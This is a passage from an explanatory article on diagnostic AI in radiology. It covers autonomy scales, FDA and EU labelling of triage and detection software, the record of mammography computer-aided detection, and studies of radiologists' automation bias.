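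Level 5 software handles a case from the initial diagnosis to the finished report. One obstacle is keeping it accurate, since performance often declines after installation. This "model decay" can occur when the images change, for example because a hospital changes its equipment, or when a disease becomes more or less common. It can also occur when the relationship between image and diagnosis changes, for instance because doctors redefine a disease. Someone therefore has to keep monitoring and adjusting the system. The paper also names legal liability and radiologists' fear of losing their jobs as obstacles.

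### Who decides at level 5?

In their section on level 5, Ghuwalewala and colleagues contradict much of their definition of that level. They write that AI will be an integral part of radiology, "but the final decision will be made by human radiologists". They expect software to make preliminary diagnoses, annotate scans and generate reports under a radiologist's supervision. On their own scale, this is level 2, where no diagnosis is final without the radiologist's approval.

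A level can be defined without expecting anyone to reach it, and no car has reached SAE International's level 5. But the paper keeps the radiologist on the grounds that only a human expert's knowledge can enable a reliable diagnosis. That would also rule out levels 3 and 4, where software makes diagnoses without a radiologist checking each one. If that reason is wrong, the paper would have to give another one for the radiologist to have the last word, such as accountability or the patient's preference.

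Its conclusion makes a different argument, that replacing drivers entirely may make sense but replacing doctors could be harmful. This view of what radiology should do is compatible with a six-level scale as long as the top level is not the goal. But the paper calls level 5 the "ultimate stage" and describes what would enable progress from each level to the next, so the scale looks like a path to follow. J3016 avoids this by treating its levels as categories.

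Many radiologists share the preference for human control. *From resistance to reliance*, a 2026 interview study, found that 15 of 18 radiologists raised human agency and oversight as an ethical concern. They consistently stressed keeping final authority over the diagnosis, and several warned against sending AI results straight to patients or other doctors. Interviews can't establish how accurate the software is without a radiologist.

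### A scale with a level 0.1

Another scale has levels 0, 0.1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. It comes from a 2024 practical guide to European Union law by Morales Santos and colleagues, four radiologists at Spanish hospitals, who credited the Canadian white paper and the DeepTek paper for similar levels. Neither Tang's scale nor DeepTek's has a decimal level, so the Spanish radiologists probably added level 0.1. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, a 2025 legal review by Ungureanu, Matei and Malita in Timișoara, Romania, reproduces the scale.

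| Level | What the software does | What the radiologist checks | What happens to the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Traditional | Nothing | Everything | Radiologist writes it |
| 0.1. Older computer-aided detection | Marks possible lesions | Everything | Radiologist writes it |
| 1. Partial automation | Makes recommendations | Every recommendation | Radiologist approves all of them |
| 2. Conditional automation | Separates normal from suspicious scans for one indication | Positive and unclear results | Radiologist approves positive results; normal reports rest on the software's prediction |
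| 3. High automation | Proposes diagnoses for one indication | Complex cases the software cannot settle | Radiologist approves those cases; all other reports rest on the software's prediction |
| 4. Total automation | Interprets scans for all indications and recommends further imaging | Nothing | Software sends a finished report to the patient's record |

Levels 0.1 and 1 differ legally. At both, the radiologist reads every scan and makes every decision. But under the Spanish proposal, the first-generation detection software at level 0.1 is not, strictly speaking, an AI system, so the EU's requirement of human oversight does not apply to it. A scale for describing the radiologist's work would not need this extra level. It makes sense in a guide to legal duties, although it depends on the law's definition of AI, which can change.

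Some names also refer to different levels. "Conditional automation" is level 3 for SAE and DeepTek but level 2 here, and "high automation" is level 3 instead of level 4. A contract or hospital policy that uses "level 2" therefore needs to specify the scale.

In the earlier example, software clears 545 of 1,000 chest X-rays, five of them from patients who are ill. At level 2 on the DeepTek scale, a radiologist would still look at all 1,000. At level 2 on the Spanish scale, the radiologist would look at only the other 455, and the five ill patients would receive normal reports.

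Morales Santos and colleagues still mark level 2 as having radiologist oversight. They seem to mean oversight of the system, since they describe the software at levels 2 and 3 as an assistant that acts alone in specified situations under "regular and periodic" supervision. A radiologist might, for instance, review a sample of the cleared scans every month. They also warn that a radiologist who issues a normal report without checking a wrong AI result could face criminal charges. They wrote while the EU's AI Act was still a draft and believed it did not allow high-risk systems to act autonomously. By their reading, then, level 2 needed at least some evidence of supervision to be legal, but they did not specify how much.

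They also assign liability by level. At level 1, the radiologist is liable. At levels 2 and 3, the radiologist is liable first, but can claim that the product was defective after showing that they supervised diligently and that the system caused the error. At level 4, no radiologist is involved, so the law would have to rely on liability without fault. In *From resistance to reliance*, half of the 18 radiologists were willing to take full responsibility for AI-related errors, four were unsure, and four thought developers should be responsible, particularly when AI works without supervision.

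In the Romanian version, Ungureanu and colleagues write that at level 2 the radiologist also describes the normal cases, using the software's prediction. The Spanish article says only that a report "is issued", without saying by whom. If the software issues it, level 2 is autonomous reporting of normal scans. If a radiologist writes it from the prediction without opening the scan, the report carries a doctor's name but the patient is no better protected. If the radiologist opens the scan, the software saves some writing, but the radiologist still has to read the scan. Level 2 covers all three arrangements, and which one is used matters a great deal to the five patients in the example.

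According to both articles, no completely autonomous AI was in use in radiology. On this scale, completely autonomous software interprets scans for every indication, so software that reports one kind of scan on its own could still have been in use.

### Dividing the work by task or by case

None of the numbered scales gives detection, interpretation and reporting each its own level. They merge the steps in different ways.

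| Proposal | Detection | Interpretation | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walach (2018) | Levels 1 and 2, with diagnosis | An aid at levels 1 and 2, alone from level 3 | No level of its own |
| DeepTek (2022) | Merged with interpretation | An aid at level 2, alone from level 3 | Automatic at level 5 |
| Spanish scale (2024) | Level 0.1, for older software | An aid at level 1, alone from level 2 for normal scans | Follows the interpretation from level 2 |

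The DeepTek scale is partly a list of tasks that software takes over, starting with storage, then prioritisation, diagnosis and finally the report. This order matches how the technology developed up to 2022, but the later tasks do not depend on the earlier ones. A program that drafts a report for a radiologist to correct does a level 5 task under level 2 supervision. Prioritisation is lower on the scale, but it can be fully automatic while the radiologist still reads every scan.

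From level 2 upward, the levels of the Spanish scale differ mostly in which cases the software closes on its own. It starts with normal scans, then adds straightforward abnormal ones, and finally closes all of them. This is closer to what a patient or insurer would ask, which is whether a doctor looked at the scan. The scale is less informative about software that helps with only part of a case. Marking a spot, rating it and wording the conclusion would probably all be level 1, provided the radiologist approved the result.

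In a July 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol argued that AI designed to work alongside radiologists had fallen short of expectations, and that the two should have clearly separate roles. They proposed no numbered levels, although Topol had applied the driving levels to medicine in 2019. The Radiological Society of North America, which publishes the journal, describes the editorial in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*.

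Rajpurkar and Topol proposed three arrangements, which an RSNA press release summarises. In the first, AI starts, for example by assembling the patient's history from health records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In the second, the radiologist goes first, and AI then writes the report and suggests follow-up. These two arrangements divide the tasks within a single case. The third divides the cases, so that AI handles some alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the rest get both. According to AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*, Rajpurkar and Topol favoured the third, which could work by having AI rule out normal scans, assigning readers by risk, or sorting cases by complexity.

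A hospital could use all three at once. AI might close a clearly normal chest X-ray, collect the earlier results for a doubtful one, and write up a third after the radiologist has read it. Rajpurkar and Topol's scheme can describe each of these uses, but it does not specify who must be available when the AI is wrong, as the driving levels do through the fallback. A hospital would still have to decide whether a radiologist is on call for the X-rays that AI closes alone, who audits them, and who signs the reports.

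## How do regulators label what a diagnostic AI may do?

When the FDA allows a company to sell diagnostic software, it authorises an intended use and does not assign an autonomy level. The intended use covers what the software is for, which patients and scans it suits, who may use it, and what part its output may play in their decisions.

One example is a program from the Australian company Annalise.ai, now Harrison.ai, that looks for bleeding in the brain. The label that the FDA (2023) cleared limits it to CT scans of the head taken without contrast dye, in patients aged 22 or over, and to clinicians qualified to read such scans. These limits amount to an operating domain. The program is assistive because its results may move a scan up the queue but are not intended "to be used on a standalone basis for clinical decision making".

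The usual route to the US market is 510(k) clearance, in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025. The older product must have the same intended use. Annalise.ai, for instance, compared its program with another company's triage software. Neither product could serve as the precedent for a program that replaces the radiologist, however accurate the new program was, because that would be a new intended use and would need a different route.

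### Four types of device

US federal rules group radiology software into device types. Four of these types cover software that looks for signs of disease, and all four are in class II, the middle of three risk classes. For each type, the rules specify the tests a company must run and the information the label must include. The table summarises the definitions in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the rules.

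| Device type | What the software may show | When the radiologist sees it | What it may not do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, CADt (892.2080) | An alert that a scan may be urgent | Before reading the scan | Point to a place on the image or remove scans from the queue | Accuracy of the software alone, and effective triage, such as a shorter time to review |
| Detection, CADe (892.2070) | Marks on suspicious areas | During interpretation, in the order the label describes | Replace the radiologist's review, triage scans or recommend a diagnosis | Accuracy of the software alone, and better performance by readers who use it |
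| Diagnosis, CADx (892.2060) | Information on how suspicious a lesion is for cancer | While assessing the lesion | Make the diagnosis or decide on treatment | As for detection |
| Detection and diagnosis, CADe/x (892.2090) | Marks and an assessment of fractures, lesions or other findings | In the order the label describes | Replace a clinician's complete review | As for detection, with test readers whose training and experience match the intended users' |

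The FDA created the triage type in a February 2018 order, which it later added to the federal rules (FDA, 2020). Triage software runs alongside normal care, which "remains the default option for all cases". The FDA's product-code entry for triage software excludes any information from the image analysis "other than triage and notification". A radiologist who opens a flagged scan therefore knows that it may show a problem, but has to find the problem without the software's help.

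Detection software may mark the location of a possible abnormality on an image. The FDA moved it from class III, the highest-risk class, to class II in January 2020 with *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020). The label must explain how to read with the software. In one method, the radiologist finishes an unaided reading before turning on the marks, which takes longer but keeps the software from influencing the radiologist's first opinion. A concurrent aid shows the marks from the start.

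DeepTek sells its chest X-ray software in the US as a "concurrent reading aid for radiologists", according to the record published by Innolitics. This is level 2 on DeepTek's own six-level scale.

In a 2026 decision that Carey describes, the FDA explained that diagnosis software scores a suspicious finding the user has defined. So it can help a radiologist decide whether a lump looks malignant, but it cannot help with a lump the radiologist has overlooked.

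Software of the combined detection and diagnosis type can do either job, and the rule is not limited to cancer. The FDA (2026) cleared DeepHealth's Saige-Dx under this type in June.

### Testing the reader or testing the software

A reader study measures how well doctors do with and without the software. Each doctor usually reads the same scans both ways, without seeing the correct answers. For qXR-Detect, a chest X-ray detection program from Qure.ai, 18 doctors (radiologists, emergency physicians and family doctors) read 301 cases.

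In the Innolitics record for qXR-Detect, readers' AUC rose from 0.847 without the software to 0.872 with it. The AUC is the chance that a reader will rate a randomly chosen abnormal scan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A stricter measure, which also considers whether readers marked the right place, rose from 0.689 to 0.751. The larger gain on this measure makes sense because detection software should help most with locating findings. However, results from a reader study don't always carry over to clinics, as early mammography software showed.

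Triage software does not need a reader study. Annalise.ai tested its brain program on scans from five US hospital networks and compared its results with neuroradiologists' judgements. For bleeding between the skull and the brain on thin-slice scans, the program caught 91.4% of cases at its lowest cut-off and correctly cleared 86.7% of scans without it. At the highest cut-off, it caught 86.5% and cleared 96.9%. With thicker slices, it caught only 82.4% at the lowest cut-off, so its accuracy depends partly on scanner settings.

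Companies also measure how fast the alerts arrive. Annalise.ai's program took an average of 81.6 seconds in a bench test of 277 scans with bleeding. Innolitics lists an average notification time of 0.37 minutes for a rival product, NeuroICH, compared with 18.3 minutes in standard care. These times matter only if someone acts on the alert, and the Annalise.ai test did not measure how soon a radiologist opened the scan or whether patients were treated earlier.

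Harrison.ai considers reader studies too expensive and often unlike real practice. In a blog post, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, it supports a proposal to accept tests of the software alone as the main evidence, since clinicians routinely check what AI recommends. The FDA, which refused the company's request to exempt some of this software from review, doubts that clinicians will always notice mistakes. Radiologists often cannot tell a correct mark on a mammogram from a false alarm without a biopsy. Tests of the software alone would also not show whether doctors trust it too much. The company's complaint about realism is fair, but it supports studies in working hospitals as much as it supports testing without readers.

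### One algorithm, several labels

An image algorithm typically produces a score and, in many cases, a map of the suspicious area. The software around it can use the score to reorder a queue, draw the map on the scan, or show both to the radiologist. The company chooses which functions to offer and collects the evidence each one needs. One algorithm can therefore be used in several products with different labels.

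In September 2026, the FDA cleared DeepHealth's Chest XRay as detection software for four categories of findings: nodules, consolidation (areas of lung filled with fluid or other material), abnormalities in the centre of the chest, and abnormalities around the lungs, such as a collapsed lung. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes the clearance as "adjunctive", meaning that the software assists a doctor's own reading. The software is built on a foundation model, which is trained broadly on many images and then adapted to particular tasks. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that European customers already use a product based on the same model for more than 2.8 million examinations a year.

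The model may have learned far more than the label covers. Under the detection rule, the software can mark a collapsed lung, but moving that patient up the queue would be triage. The underlying technology did not determine either label, since another company, Aidoc, also used a foundation model but has a triage clearance for its rib fracture software, as The ICE Community reports.

Companies also often leave functions out of their US products, according to Harrison.ai's petition for the exemption, which is summarised in AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. Harrison.ai's own brain CT software detects up to 130 findings abroad, while its US clearances cover 13 uses across chest X-rays and brain CT together. The company attributes this to the cost of the evidence. That may be true, but a shorter list of findings also means that the FDA has seen test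 results for each one.

### A brain haemorrhage under three labels

Suppose an algorithm checks 1,000 head CT scans, 100 of which show bleeding. It catches 95% of the bleeds and correctly clears 92% of the other scans, close to the figures for NeuroICH. It flags 167 scans, 72 of them wrongly, and clears 833, including five that show bleeding.

| Label | What the software does | Scans a radiologist reads | The five missed bleeds |
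|---|---|---|---|
| Triage only | Moves 167 scans up the queue | All 1,000 | Wait for a normal reading |
| Adjunct | Marks suspected bleeds on the images | All 1,000 | Depend on the radiologist noticing them without a mark |
| Standalone, normal scans | Issues 833 normal results | The other 167 | Go out as normal |

With the triage label, most patients with a bleed get a faster reading, and the radiologist's work is otherwise much the same. The five missed patients may wait a little longer than before, because every scan that moves up pushes others back, even though Annalise.ai's program never lowers a scan's priority. This is why the labels state that the absence of an alert means nothing. The label for CuraRad-ICH, another triage program, is typical. According to Innolitics, the program is not meant to be the sole basis for decisions, "nor is it intended to rule out hemorrhage".

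An adjunct label lets software mark possible bleeding for the radiologist. Harrison.ai sells its brain software this way outside the US. Its product page, *CT Brain*, describes coloured overlays that locate findings and a product "intended to assist clinicians". The marks make a tired radiologist less likely to miss a small bleed. But the radiologist also has to dismiss false marks on 72 scans, and the lack of marks on another 833 could encourage a quicker look.

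The US has another category for software that measures. In June 2026, the FDA (2026) cleared Brainomix 360 Hyperdensity, which outlines bright areas on head CT scans that may be blood and calculates their volume. Brainomix tested how closely the program's outlines and volumes matched those of radiologists. A good result shows that the program measures bleeds well, not that it finds them. The label calls for a physician to review the original images too.

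A standalone label for normal scans would change much more. An emergency doctor would get a "no bleeding" result before any radiologist had opened the scan, and might send the patient home or give a clot-dissolving drug, which can kill someone with a bleed. Radiologists would have 833 fewer scans to read. None of the four US device types allows this. To justify it, a company would need to show how the software performs on its own in ordinary practice, including on poor-quality scans and unusual patients, and who would catch its mistakes. Evidence that the software improves radiologists' performance would be irrelevant, because no radiologist would read these scans.

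### Europe

In the European Union, the manufacturer defines the product's intended purpose, which plays the same role as intended use. The intended purpose determines the risk class (I, IIa, IIb or III). Software that provides information for diagnosis is normally at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The four risk categories of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum similarly depend on how serious the patient's condition is and how much weight the software's output has in the decision.

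For devices in class IIa and above, a notified body must assess the manufacturer's evidence and quality system. Notified bodies are independent organisations appointed by national authorities, and many are private companies. Once the notified body issues a certificate, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU. In the US, by contrast, a government agency, the FDA, decides on clearance itself.

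Annalise.ai's brain software, which identifies up to 130 findings and can prioritise scans, received its CE mark in class IIb, according to the press release *Annalise Enterprise CTB now CE marked as class IIb* (2023). The risk class reflects the harm a wrong result could do. A patient who wants to know whether a radiologist read the scan would need to know the software's intended purpose instead. According to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026), a certificate that the company Vara received in September 2026 lets its software report normal breast screening exams in 32 European countries without direct review by a radiologist.

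### Use beyond the label

Doctors in the US are free to use a product outside its label, according to BioWorld's *FDA advises on intended use of software*. In radiology, this can happen unintentionally. For example, a stroke team used to receiving alerts may start to treat the absence of one as a sign that the patient isn't having a stroke.

In April 2022, the FDA wrote to healthcare providers about software that looks for blockages in the brain's large arteries, a common cause of stroke. Information from real-world use suggested that providers might not know the software was only for triage. The letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), warned that an unflagged patient might still have a blockage, that some programs do not check every artery, and that relying on the software for diagnosis could lead to injury or death.

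The FDA repeated its advice in July 2023 after an FDA-funded study suggested the same lack of awareness, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues reminder on use of CADt devices*. Neither version of the letter reports how many hospitals misused the software or whether any patients were harmed. The warnings are good evidence that the FDA was worried, but readers can infer little from them about how common the problem is.

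The alerts could easily be misused. Rapid NCCT Stroke, which looks for bleeds and blocked arteries, can send alerts with small preview images by email or to a mobile device. Its label says the previews are not for diagnosis, but when minutes matter, a surgeon or neurologist may see one before a radiologist has read the full scan. Vivek Bansal, a doctor quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, thought any over-reliance might come from teams trying to do the right thing under time pressure.

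More recent labels are blunter. In March 2026, the FDA (2026) cleared a Harrison.ai program that flags suspected strokes caused by a lack of blood flow. Its label warns that it is "not intended to be a rule-out device". The program does not cover strokes in the brainstem, for example, so it could miss one even when working perfectly.

Marketing can give a different impression. Harrison.ai's page for its brain CT software, aimed at customers in many countries, advertises a negative predictive value of 99.6% for several urgent findings, "bolstering confidence for critical decision-making". Negative predictive value is the share of cleared scans that are actually clear. In the example above it would be 828 out of 833, or 99.4%, even though the algorithm missed one bleed in twenty. The figure is high mainly because most of the scans had no bleed.

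## What did computer-aided detection in mammography show about assistive software?

Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, the breast X-rays used in cancer screening, has the longest record of any assistive AI in radiology. US radiologists have used it since 1998 and have always made the final decision on every scan. On the Spanish scale, the early versions are at level 0.1, just above no software. Large studies in ordinary clinics did not show that the older software did some good and little harm, as one might expect of a tool that can only point things out. Results from trials of newer software look much better.

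### The second look

In June 1998 the FDA approved the first of these products, the ImageChecker M1000 from R2 Technology in California. Mammograms were still on film, so the machine scanned each one with a laser. A computer then searched the digital copy for possible signs of cancer, and a monitor showed the image with the suspicious areas marked. According to the approval entry reproduced in the device database Beudamed, the product's purpose was "minimizing observational oversights".

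The radiologist had to finish an unaided reading before switching on the software's markers, as with some detection software today. The markers then prompted a second look at the original film (FDA, 1998).

The FDA estimated that for every 80 cancers US radiologists found at screening, they missed another 20. They had overlooked about half of those 20, and the other half had visible features that looked benign. Markers should help mainly with the overlooked half, because a radiologist who has already judged a spot harmless learns little from a marker on it. In R2's own studies, which covered more than 40,000 mammograms, radiologists went from finding about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. That gain would be about eight of the ten overlooked cancers, close to the best result the software could be expected to produce.

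The fixed order should also protect patients. If the radiologist's first opinion stands and the markers can only add to it, the software cannot cause a missed cancer. At worst, it wastes time and leads to more tests for healthy women.

### Paying for it

By 2001, radiologists were using computer-aided detection software on fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms. Medicare increased its payment for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. Ungureanu and colleagues estimated that it was used in 92% of all US screening by 2016. Along with the payment increase, the move from film to digital mammography probably contributed to this growth, because it made the software easier to install.

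By 2015 Medicare was paying roughly $7 extra per examination for the use of computer-aided detection, and many private insurers were paying more than $20, for a total of over $400 million a year. Insurers paid whether or not the software found anything. The payments began before any large study had followed women screened with the software to see which of them had cancer.

### What happened in US clinics

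Joshua Fenton, a family doctor at the University of California, Davis, led the first large study of this kind, published in 2007. His team linked 429,345 screening mammograms from 43 facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado to cancer registries, which showed who was diagnosed within a year. Seven of the facilities started using the software between 1998 and 2002, so the team could compare those facilities' results before and after.

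The radiologist Constance Lehman led a larger study, published in 2015, of 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. They used the software on about four-fifths of the mammograms.

| | Fenton, before | Fenton, after | Lehman, without | Lehman, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
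| Women recalled for more tests | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In Fenton's study, the clearest effect was the extra recalls. Biopsies rose by about a fifth, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms, and the number of cancers found hardly changed. The rise in sensitivity could easily have been due to chance, because only 156 women screened with the software had cancer. Fenton's team estimated that measuring the effect on sensitivity properly would take about 750,000 mammograms. Assuming the rise was real, they calculated that the software led to 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found.

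The mix of cancers also changed, with ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells are still confined to a milk duct, rising from 28% to 37% of the cancers found. DCIS often shows up as tiny specks of calcium, which the software was good at marking. Some cases would become invasive if untreated and others would never cause harm, so finding more of them is not clearly a benefit.

The seven facilities had higher specificity than the other 36 before they adopted the software and lower specificity afterwards, while their patients and radiologists stayed much the same. That change is hard to explain without the software, even if the facilities differed from the others in ways nobody recorded. A fairer objection is that all seven used one product, in versions dating from 2002 or earlier. A follow-up summarised in NEJM Clinician covered 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres up to 2006.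 The recall rate rose by much less, from 8.4% to 8.9%, and sensitivity again did not change.

Lehman's study dealt with several of these objections. Its mammograms were digital, and leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference. It did not find the extra recalls seen earlier, but it found no sign of a benefit either. Among the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Lehman's team advised caution because this result came from a subgroup and radiologists may have used the software on harder cases. If the result is right, though, the second look did not protect patients as intended, because markers that only add to a first opinion cannot lower sensitivity.

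*JAMA Internal Medicine* published a commentary by Fenton alongside Lehman's paper. The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* (2015) recommends that Medicare stop covering computer-aided detection.

### One reader with software, or two readers

In Britain two radiologists usually read each screening mammogram, so British researchers asked whether software could replace the second one. In an early study of 6,111 women, the software raised a single reader's sensitivity by only 1.3%, while a second reader raised it by 8.2% (Ridley, 2005, *CAD falls short of double reading for breast cancer detection*).

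*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports the CADET II trial, which randomised 31,057 women at three English centres. For most of the women, the same mammograms were read both by two readers and by one reader using the software. Two readers found 199 of 227 cancers, and one reader with software found 198. The single reader recalled 3.9% of women, against 3.4% for two readers, a small but statistically significant difference.

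The 227 cancers are those that either method found at screening, according to NEJM Clinician's summary. The trial therefore could not show how many cancers both methods missed. The two methods found nearly the same number of cancers, but each found 28 or 29 that the other did not. One reader with software was better at spotting areas denser than the matching part of the other breast, and two readers were better at spotting distorted tissue, according to Yee's *Double readers top CAD in finding breast tissue deformities*.

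CADET II is hard to reconcile with the US results. If a second reader helps and the software is as good as a second reader, then the software should have helped single readers in the US. CADET II had no group with one reader and no software, so it did not test whether the software helps a single reader. Radiologists in a trial may also be more careful than those in a busy clinic to finish their own reading before they turn on the markers. Neither US study recorded whether radiologists did this, so it is only a possible explanation for the different results.

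### Why the early studies looked better

Much of the early evidence came from reader studies that used test sets, collections of mammograms with far more cancers than usual. For example, in the 2003 paper *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD) of interval cancers*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 earlier mammograms, reported as normal, of women who were later diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds. Radiologists spotted the cancer in 42.1% of readings with the software and 32.2% without it. They also recalled more of the healthy women with the software, 23.9% instead of 16.9%.

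A quarter of the women in that test had cancer, compared with about one in 200 in ordinary screening, so a mark in screening is much more likely to be false. The software put nearly three marks on each case. Lehman's team calculated that even if the software raised sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic estimate, a radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find one extra cancer per 1,000 women. After the first few hundred, a radiologist has good reason to expect the next mark to be false. A separate reader study of digital mammograms, which Lehman's team cites, found that on the whole the marks did not influence radiologists.

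The absence of a mark can do more damage. In another study Lehman's team cites, radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if the software had left it unmarked. Software that only adds marks can therefore still lower sensitivity. A radiologist who expects the marks may read less carefully before seeing them, or may turn them on early and look mainly at the marked areas.

Radiologists also read mammograms differently in a study than at work. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence and artificial intelligence decision support*, gave radiologists 758 old Swedish screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. In the original screening, the hospital's radiologists had caught 61% of these cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. The radiologists in the study, working without AI, caught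 81% and cleared only 67%. Nobody had told them how many cancers to expect, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually noticed the high proportion and became quicker to flag a scan. The baseline in a reader study can therefore differ from how the same radiologists perform at work, and gains measured against it may not carry over.

### Newer software in Sweden and Germany

Current mammography software uses deep learning, in which a neural network learns to recognise cancer from a very large number of labelled images. It makes far fewer false marks than earlier software, and researchers have tested it on real screening populations at a much earlier stage.

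The strongest evidence comes from the Swedish MASAI trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its full results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the investigators randomised 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. According to Lund University, the software in the AI group marked suspicious findings for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it.

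Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, and specificity was 98.5% in both. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a mammogram that seemed normal. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This 12% difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The investigators had decided in advance to accept the AI as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, which they narrowly did.

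The two results fit together less neatly than they seem to. Sensitivity counts cancers found at screening as a share of those plus the interval cancers, so the published figures imply how many cancers screening found per 1,000 women:

with AI: 1.55 × 0.805 / 0.195 ≈ 6.4

without AI: 1.76 × 0.738 / 0.262 ≈ 5.0

Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers were only 0.2 per 1,000 lower. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have surfaced before the next screening round. Finding them early may save lives, but some may be slow-growing cancers that would never have needed treatment. Encouragingly, the interval cancers in the AI group included fewer invasive ones (75 against 89) and fewer larger than two centimetres (38 against 48). The investigators presented these only as descriptive counts.

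The trial tested a whole procedure, so it cannot show whether the marks, the risk scores or the combination produced the gain. It does show that the procedure as a whole improved screening. The US paid for the older software without first asking whether using it would do the same.

### When radiologists choose whether to use it

The German PRAIM study was larger and closer to everyday practice, but it was not randomised. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read each examination, and each could choose whether to use an AI viewer made by Vara, a Berlin company that employed some of the paper's authors. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the viewer.

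Vara's software tagged examinations it rated clearly unsuspicious as "normal" in the worklist. For those it rated highly suspicious, it had a "safety net" that worked like the second look of 1998, except that the software enforced the order. The radiologist first read the mammogram without any marks. An alert appeared only if the radiologist called the mammogram unsuspicious. It outlined the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

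Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts, about one for every 117 women in the AI group. They changed their minds on 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women had breast cancer. About one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one mark in thousands under the optimistic estimate for the older software. Eisemann and colleagues count all 204 as cancers that radiologists would otherwise have missed, although the second reader might have caught some of them. It is not yet known how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also correct.

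Overall, after adjustment, the AI group had 6.7 cancers detected per 1,000 women and the control group 5.7, and the AI group had a slightly lower recall rate. The raw detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The adjustment matters because some radiologists read all the mammograms tagged "normal" in the AI viewer, where they could go through them quickly, and then switched to their old software for the rest. The old software could zoom in on all four images at once and made it easier to discuss doubtful cases with colleagues who also used it. As a result, the control group got more than its share of suspicious mammograms.

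Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. They gave the most weight to examinations that could equally well have ended up in either group, and ran a placebo analysis, in which the effect of AI almost disappeared, as it should have. The correction seems sound, but the result depends heavily on it, and a randomised trial would not have needed it. More than half of the increase in detection was DCIS, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance. Figures for interval cancers will take a few more years.

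### When the software is wrong

A radiologist with the final say should be able to correct the software's mistakes. Experiments on automation bias test this by giving radiologists wrong advice on purpose.

In the best-known one, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw a suggested rating for each one, which they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

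| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the advice was wrong. However, the AI was fictitious, and the researchers chose how often its advice would be wrong. The experiment shows how strongly a suggestion can influence a radiologist, but not how many patients a real product would harm, which depends on how often that product errs and on which cases.

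Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used a commercial program made by Lunit. Six weeks after their first reading, the radiologists reread the same 758 mammograms with the AI's score and marks on the screen from the start. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. They found 16 cancers they had missed the first time but missed 39 they had found. Almost all the changes were from positive to negative. The first reader changed 66 readings from positive to negative and only two from negative to positive, and the second reader changed 102 and four. About a third of the changes to negative were mistakes, most often where the signs were subtle, such as slightly distorted tissue. Some of these changes are probably ordinary inconsistency, since the two readings were weeks apart, but inconsistency alone would not be so one-sided.

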